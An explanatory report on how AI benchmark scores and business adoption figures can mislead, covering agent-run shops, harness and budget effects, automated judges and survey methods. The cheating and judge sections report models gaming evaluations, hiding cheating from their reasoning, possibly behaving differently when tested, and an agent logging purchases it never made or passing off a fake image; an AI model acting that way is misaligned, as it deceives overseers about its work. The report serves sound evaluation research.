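Most jobs are messier than METR's automatically scored time-horizon tasks. They involve other people, and much of what makes the work good is hard to state as a rule. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on the messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

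An automatic check covers only what its author thought to include. If a program tests only whether a website's new payment page works, an agent can pass with code that no colleague could maintain. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a more alarming case, in which an agent successfully uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key with it. Another agent saw that its computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. The researchers found these problems because they had written separate checks for side effects.

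Automatic checks can also be too strict, for instance by rejecting a correct answer because of its formatting, so scoring the whole work doesn't always lower a result. But METR's finding suggests that leniency is the bigger problem for agents' work, so a time horizon based on automatic scoring probably overstates the length of task for which an employer would accept the result unchanged. It would help readers of such a score to know how many of the passing results an experienced supervisor would have sent back.

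### Reliability over many steps

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which averaged 86 percent for the same five models.

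Small error rates matter more in connected work because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. If a job has *n* steps, the AI gets each one right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

chance of finishing without an error = pⁿ

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, was right on about 98 percent of single tries, and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 86 percent. If these were their success rates on each step of a 20-step job, Astra would finish without an error 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰) and Fable 5.1 only 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰).

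The *consistency* figure for the top five models is also 86 percent, but it already describes 16 answers in a row, so it doesn't belong in this formula. Those models averaged 97 percent on single tries, so if their errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right only about 60 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because their errors are concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A 20-step job could therefore go much better than the formula suggests if it avoids a model's weak points, or fail every time if it includes one.

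These error rates probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple things, since Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already answered wrong. They also asked people to answer one question from each group, and individuals were right 91 percent of the time. By the formula, someone that accurate would complete a 20-step job without an error only about 15 percent of the time. People manage much longer jobs because they notice and fix many of their mistakes.

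### How error correction changes the result

If an agent catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors before they do any damage, its success rate on each step rises from *p* to *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). With 20 steps, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected error becomes:

| Share of errors the agent fixes | 98% right at first | 86% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 5% |
| Half | 82% | 23% |
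| Nine in ten | 96% | 75% |

An agent that is right 86 percent of the time and fixes nine in ten of its errors does better than one that is right 98 percent of the time and fixes none. Agents put little effort into repairs on OSWorld 2.0, so better self-checking could raise their completion rates a lot even if they made just as many mistakes.

Some errors are hard for an agent to catch. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to misreading images, and more reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on questions about images. An agent that misreads a number on the screen may misread it again when it checks. Other errors are easy to notice but impossible to undo, such as an email sent to the wrong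 client. The formula also assumes that checking never does harm, although an agent can change something that was right and make it wrong.

Early users of Astra thought it was much better at supervising itself. The newsletter Latent.Space, which had pre-launch access, reported that Astra monitored its own experiments, stopped and restarted them as needed, and stayed coherent through billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in a single run. This is the right kind of behavior to look for, but the newsletter did not report how many errors Astra missed.

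### AI agents that run real businesses

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, puts agents in charge of small businesses. The agents order stock, hire staff and deal with suppliers, while human employees do the physical work. Unlike most benchmarks, these trials test what an agent does over weeks or months when nobody gives it a list of tasks.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, opened in April 2026. Luna uses Anthropic's Claude models. According to Huxiu, the shop lost about $62,000 in four months, partly because Luna fell behind on the rent and approved time off too readily. The size of the loss is uncertain. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that Luna's initial $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September, a drop of $40,000. The two figures could both be right if the $62,000 includes unpaid bills, which count toward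 a loss before they reduce the bank balance.

Luna had trouble with most of the demands of connected work. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that in August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder. It also kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, notes that the trial showed how hard it is for agents to act without a direct prompt. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report from the shop's first weeks, describes a random assortment of stock with far too many candles.

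There were successes as well. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, describes growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club after 13 days. The clerk who ignored some of Luna's requests still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, which Huxiu lists among the causes of the loss.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini, had a similar start. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs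 said this happened because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and Mona lost track of earlier orders when they dropped out of that text.

The café hadn't recovered by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the AI often costs at least as much as the day's revenue.

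Andon Labs has had better results with a simpler business, an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lukas Petersson, the startup's chief executive, said that after a year he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He also said that agents do best in simple operations, and that the shop and the café are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Petersson has a commercial interest in these claims because Andon Labs now offers its platform to other companies that want agents to run them.

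About 25 Fortune journalists tested a purchasing agent called Vendo by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. "When it has a singular task, it's really good," Petersson said, but many requests at once overwhelmed it. Vendo did reject a forged letter that told it to treat a request as officially approved. In 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal had talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Vendo's refusal may be a sign of progress, though refusing to buy prohibited goods is probably easier than resisting a persuasive customer who wants a discount.

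### What one trial can show

One trial can prove that something is possible. Mona got the outdoor seating permits, so an AI agent can get through that kind of bureaucracy at least once. A trial can also reveal failures that a benchmark's designers wouldn't have thought to test for, such as the 3,000 gloves.

The results from Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI called Luna, can't show how often agents succeed or how much of a loss is the AI's fault. Many new shops with human managers lose money too, so estimating what Luna cost the shop would require a comparison with a similar one under a human manager. Publicity also distorts the results in both directions, because it attracts visitors who want to see the AI and have no interest in the candles it sells.

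Profit also depends on the people who work with the agent. Humans reviewed Luna's decision to dismiss the employee and carried it out, and SFGate's reporter complained that people still had to approve whatever Luna decided. One clerk said he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist." Each time he ignores a bad instruction, the shop's results improve and Luna looks more capable than it is. A log of every approval, correction and ignored instruction would be better evidence of the agent's ability than the shop's accounts.

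Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This would provide the human comparison that the shop lacks, and a company could repeat it with each new model. But it would test only the AI's decisions, not their consequences. If the AI set a price too high, no customers would leave, and it would never have to deal with the unsold stock.

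## Checking a test score before relying on it

The people who run a benchmark choose the harness, the judges, the spending limit and how to treat cheating. Changing any of these can move a score more than a new model does. The checks below start with those an outsider can make from the published details, followed by those that are harder to settle from outside, such as whether a model has already seen the questions.

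### The harness: Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 abstract games that come without instructions, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has to experiment to learn what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with this baseline, so a model that finds the solution by trying everything scores lower than one that works out the rules quickly.

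GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. It scored 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models. This harness carries the private reasoning forward and condenses the game record when it gets too long.

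Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort. Even with the effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from how the harness handles earlier moves rather than how long the model thinks. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

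The choice of harness can also change which model comes first:

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a higher score for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, though it can't be the standard one. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 when each model's best listed score is used.

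The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize gave this reason for defending it when OpenAI published its July results. The standard score also shows how well a model decides for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It is also more informative at the moment, because the best scores are all so close to 100 percent that they barely separate the models.

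The Provider Adapter score better predicts what a customer will get, because OpenAI's own products also keep the model's reasoning and condense long records. It also allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run programs, but those results aren't comparable with human results because the human testers had no such tools.

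A low standard score can make performance look worse than it is. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from a different set of games, but it probably doesn't indicate below-average play.

**Comparisons across harnesses.** After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

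*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a December competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor and an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That is higher than Astra's standard score, but it doesn't make Qwen the better model. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, and Frieder credits the result to the combination of many such choices.

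**A score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove AGI.** ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 tests this on one kind of skill. Its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true of few jobs. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, before any model had come close to a perfect score, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now working on a successor, planned for early 2027, that will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

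### Cheating: three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model cheats on METR's tasks if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR calculated its 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
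|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, that difference equals about 16 months of progress.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for an employer, who can't use a result that only looks right, but it probably understates what the model can do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the model's ability. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

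METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied some of those scores, and its legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

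Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI safety and security, published figures on this in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or oversteps a boundary.

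| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These rates can't be used to correct scores on other tests, since METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Even a low average rate can make a score much less accurate if the cheating is concentrated on the hardest tasks, as METR's results for Sol suggest.

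The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat. When asked about the cheating, the models often failed to admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records of each run before it publishes a capability result. A score that hasn't been reviewed this way deserves less trust, especially if it is surprisingly high.

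### The judge: an automated grader on the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with AI. It built a judge that opens the AI's work and the freelancer's in the appropriate programs, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four older models, which matched the human verdicts. They then used the judge on two newer models.

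| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's result almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. It would also have exaggerated the pace of progress. The human evaluators put Opus 4.8's automation rate at about two and a half times that of the older models, but the judge put it at about six times.

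Matching the overall rate on older AI models was a weak test of the judge because nearly all of that work failed, often in obvious ways. A judge could get the total right without being able to recognize subtle faults. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. When GPT-5.5 passed off a generated picture as an image of its 3D bathroom, a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. Inspecting such a file takes skill with professional software that today's agents often lack, so an AI judge tends to miss the same things as the AI worker.

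The judge still placed both new models well above the old ones and in the right order. Its rank correlation with the human evaluators was 0.90. An automated judge can therefore help a company choose between two models, but its figures can't show how much work either could take over. The problem is smaller on GDPval, where OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

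### Computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. If the limit is too low, an agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), AISI raised these limits for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25 percent. The effect on time horizons was much larger. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80 percent horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

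Horizons are highly sensitive to the token limit because longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

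The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would cut the doubling time to about 2.9 months.

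More computing power doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, such as by running its code. A flat result can still be misleading, since some test procedures give a model no way to use extra tokens. The June paper recommends publishing a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

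A high score can also be too expensive to matter in practice. At the rate ARC Prize paid its testers, one person's attempts at all 135 games would cost about $1,700 before bonuses. Astra's runs on the semi-private games alone cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each. The most expensive run didn't get the highest score. In the standard harness, Astra scored only 35.2 percent with no reasoning, at almost twice the cost of its run at maximum effort.

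### Number of attempts

Some scores count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would solve 67 percent of tasks with five attempts if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.8⁵). The real gain is usually smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the successful one. A program can do this for code by running a test. For office work like the tasks in GDPval, a professional takes 109 minutes on average to review one version, so checking five would take about nine hours, longer than doing the task by hand.

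The June paper distinguishes between repeated attempts in which the model decides whether to try again and those in which it is told whether its last answer was correct. A worker with a new problem wouldn't have that feedback. A reader judging whether a system is dependable needs a different figure, such as the consistency results of Kelly and colleagues, which require success on every try.

Developers can also run a test several times under different settings and publish the best result. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The score of a rival, Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8 percent to 78 percent and then to 83 percent.

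Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call the repeated runs "benchmaxxing". OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that figures routinely change in the last hours before a launch. The changes make a lead of two or three points in a launch table weak evidence. They didn't all favor OpenAI, so they don't prove that it was selecting its best results. Chen suggested that companies explain each revision, which would help readers judge it.

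### Test material in the training data

A model whose training data included a test's questions may have memorized the answers. To limit this, ARC Prize keeps some tasks out of public view. It reports top scores only on its semi-private and private sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The semi-private set isn't fully secret, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers.

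Public and semi-private sets can give different results. In ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones. The public games may simply be easier, so the gap doesn't prove that Sol had seen them. But because of the gap, Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games with OpenAI's settings can't be compared directly with Astra's scores on the semi-private ones.

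The tests of paid work differ in the same way. GDPval's published scores come from public tasks, whereas nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has trained on public tasks, or on close imitations of them, because developers don't release their training data. If a score rises on a public test without a similar rise on a private test of the same skill, it is reasonable to suspect contamination.

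Testing a model on material newer than its training data is the best protection against memorized answers. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ended. That data could have included information about the first game in the series, but Sol couldn't have memorized the challenge.

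### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently during the test. This matters most for tests of behavior, since a model could avoid cheating only when its input looks like a test. A model could also distort tests of ability if it had a reason to hide what it can do.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without saying so. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence either way.

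Tests that look like ordinary use are harder for a model to recognize, so their results are more likely to hold in practice. OpenAI tried this approach by having Sol respond to samples of users' real conversations with its predecessor. In about one of every 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. These findings don't show how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its ability score, so for now readers can only treat that suspicion as a source of uncertainty.

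### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A score can pass every other check and still measure something narrower than the test's name suggests. OpenAI's best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8 percent with Sol to 62.7 percent with Astra, but both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The two tests contain different tasks, which can't be identified from the tests' names.

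The definition of AGI behind a test also matters. EconoTimes notes that ARC Prize focuses on how efficiently a system learns, while OpenAI's charter focuses on economically valuable work. A system could learn new games faster than any person and still be unable to prepare a set of accounts. Astra's launch figures include no GDPval result, so they provide the least evidence on the charter's standard of economically valuable work.

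AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no generally accepted test for AGI and warns against combining the achievements of different systems. No single OpenAI model that people can use has done everything that the company's models have done between them. OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of calling Astra's launch the start of an AGI era. But a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped formalize and verify it. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

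### A checklist for a new score

| Check | Question | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Did all the models run in the same setup? | A bare setup understates what a product can do |
| Cheating | Who reviewed the runs, and how did they count violations? | Missed cheating overstates ability; counting it as failure can understate it |
| Judge | Did people grade the newest models' work? | Automated judges can overstate new models |
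| Budget | Was the score still rising at the spending limit? | A low limit understates ability, especially on long tasks |
| Attempts | Is this one try, the best of several, or success every time? | The best of several overstates reliability |
| Training data | Are the questions private or new? | Familiar questions overstate ability |
| Awareness | Could the model tell that it was a test? | Unknown for ability; may flatter behavior |
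| Validity | Which tasks does the test contain, and which system took it? | A broad name overstates what the result covers |

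## Measuring how much real work is handed to AI

Even a carefully checked test score shows only what an AI can do, not how much work people give it. Adoption figures are the usual evidence of that, but they often combine four different measures: how many people or firms use AI at all, how often they use it, which tasks they use it for, and how much they delegate without checking the result.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees do 10,000 tasks a month. Sixty of them use AI, on 1,500 tasks in total. They hand over 500 of those tasks completely and accept 100 of the results without checking them. A survey of firms would count the firm as an AI user, and a survey of workers would find that 60 percent use AI. But AI is involved in 15 percent of the tasks and does 5 percent from start to finish, and employees accept its work unchecked on 1 percent.

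### Three surveys of US firms

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 78 percent of US firms use AI. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* puts the US figure at 42.7 percent and India's at 23.4 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports the newest Census Bureau figure as 24.6 percent.

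| | Executive survey | World Bank | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 78% | 42.7% | 24.6% |
| Date | November 2025 | 2025–26 | September 21 to October 4, 2026 |
| What counts | Current use of any technology on a list | Any AI use | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Sample | Executives on a panel run by the Atlanta Fed, with about 1,000 responses a month | Formal firms | Employer businesses, with 200,000 contacted every two weeks |
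| Weighting | Four-country average weighted by each survey's sample size | Weighted average across firms | Nationally representative of businesses, not of workers |

The executive survey's average for all four countries was 69 percent in the March version of the paper. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that a later revision gives 78 percent for all surveyed firms, the same as the earlier figure for the US alone. The rise may come from a new round of answers, since the surveys now run twice a year.

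Firm size explains only part of the gap between the executive survey and the Census Bureau's data. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census data by firm size and shows that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI. That is about half the executives' figure, even though the executives answered almost a year earlier.

The list of technologies probably matters more. Executives could tick machine learning for data or images, robotics and autonomous vehicles, as well as text and visual tools. A factory that has used cameras to spot faulty packaging for years would therefore count as an AI user, even if nobody there uses a chatbot. Across the four countries, only 41 percent of firms used language models to generate text. A list also reminds people of uses they might forget when asked a general question.

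The Census Bureau's two-week window lowers its figure further, because it leaves out a firm that uses AI only for its quarterly accounts. The World Bank's measure of any AI use has no such window. Its enterprise surveys also usually leave out firms with fewer than five employees, which make up most US employers and which the Census Bureau includes.

Other figures are higher still because they come from different groups. Benaich (2026) compares the Census data with two of them in *AI adoption in 2026*. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but 36 percent of respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its sample paid for AI in September. Ramp's method misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

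### A change of wording in the Census data

The Census Bureau has the longest regular series of the three, but it changed the question partway through. It first asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not know how to answer that question, and that it missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service.

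In November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the measured rate nearly doubled to about 18 percent. A chart that joins the two series would show a surge caused mostly by the new wording. Under the new wording, adoption rose by about two-fifths, from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent 11 months later. That is much better evidence of growth than the jump from 3.7 percent.

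Short-run changes in AI use can also be misleading. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show AI use slowing at large companies. His updated version shows use rising steadily in 2026 among companies in every size group.

Firms' plans to use AI may be a useful leading indicator of actual use. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The latest figure is slightly above that range.

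Weighting firms by their number of employees changes the measured rate of AI adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32 percent of all employees. The second figure includes employees who don't use AI themselves. If three people in a 5,000-person company use it, all 5,000 count.

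Surveys of workers directly measure the share who use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with 32 percent who were employed by firms that reported using AI. The surveys differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that some employees use AI without their employer knowing or counting it.

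### How often people use AI, and for what

Most executives who use AI at work don't use it for long. Yotzov and colleagues asked how much they personally used it in a typical week:

| Weekly use | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

The average was about 1.5 hours. US executives averaged the most, at 1.7 hours, which is less than 5 percent of a 40-hour week.

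These averages depend on what the researchers assume about the heaviest users. If they count "up to 1 hour" as half an hour and "1 to 5 hours" as three, an average of 1.5 hours implies that they count the top group as about eight. If that group actually averaged 20 hours, the overall average would be 2.3.

Hours of use also become less informative as AI works more independently. Someone who spends an hour discussing a report with a chatbot counts as a heavier user than someone who spends two minutes starting an agent that writes the report. A drop in hours could mean that people have lost interest in AI or that they now trust it with whole tasks.

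The Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects several surveys of workers and firms in its Adoption Monitor. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that individual use of AI has generally risen, but that some recent surveys show a decline in use at work. Comparing surveys makes it easier to tell whether such a decline is real or comes from one survey's method.

AI use is also uneven within firms and occupations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers about their tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it.

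If one accountant uses AI to reconcile accounts and another at a similar firm doesn't, the reason is probably habit, training or company rules rather than the technology. Adoption could therefore double without any improvement in the models, so it is an imperfect measure of capability.

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index draws on records of how people use Claude, while surveys rely on what people remember. Automated classifiers process a sample of conversations, so researchers can study the results without reading people's chats.

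The classifiers first match each conversation to a task and then to the occupation that usually does it. If a biologist asks Claude to find the error in a program, the request might count as a software developer's task. Anthropic also has Claude answer a standard set of questions about each conversation, including how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether Claude succeeded.

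Anthropic then distinguishes automation, in which people hand over a task with little further input, from augmentation, in which they work on it with Claude. Its reports divide these into five patterns:

| Pattern | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Developing a plan together over several drafts |
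| Learning | Augmentation | Asking how a tax rule works |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asking Claude to check a finished calculation |

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. An API lets a company's software send requests to a model, so there may be no person in the conversation.

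The split on Claude.ai has barely moved since. The trade site PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026. Automation through the API fell sharply over the same period, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. So neither series is good evidence that people are delegating more.

### Delegation to chatbots and agents

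The clearest recent evidence of delegation comes from comparing Anthropic's products. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rates Claude's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

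In chat and Cowork, for example, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Better models explain only part of the gap in autonomy between Claude Code and other conversations. Anthropic's more capable Opus models handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of the other conversations. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. People therefore delegate more partly because the product makes it easier, so delegation can rise because of a new app as well as a more capable model.

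Counting conversations can hide this shift. Suppose someone has 100 five-minute chats and five three-hour agent sessions in a month. The agent sessions make up less than 5 percent of the conversations but 64 percent of the AI's running time. The automation share on Claude.ai could therefore stay stable while people delegate much more work elsewhere.

### What one company's users can't show

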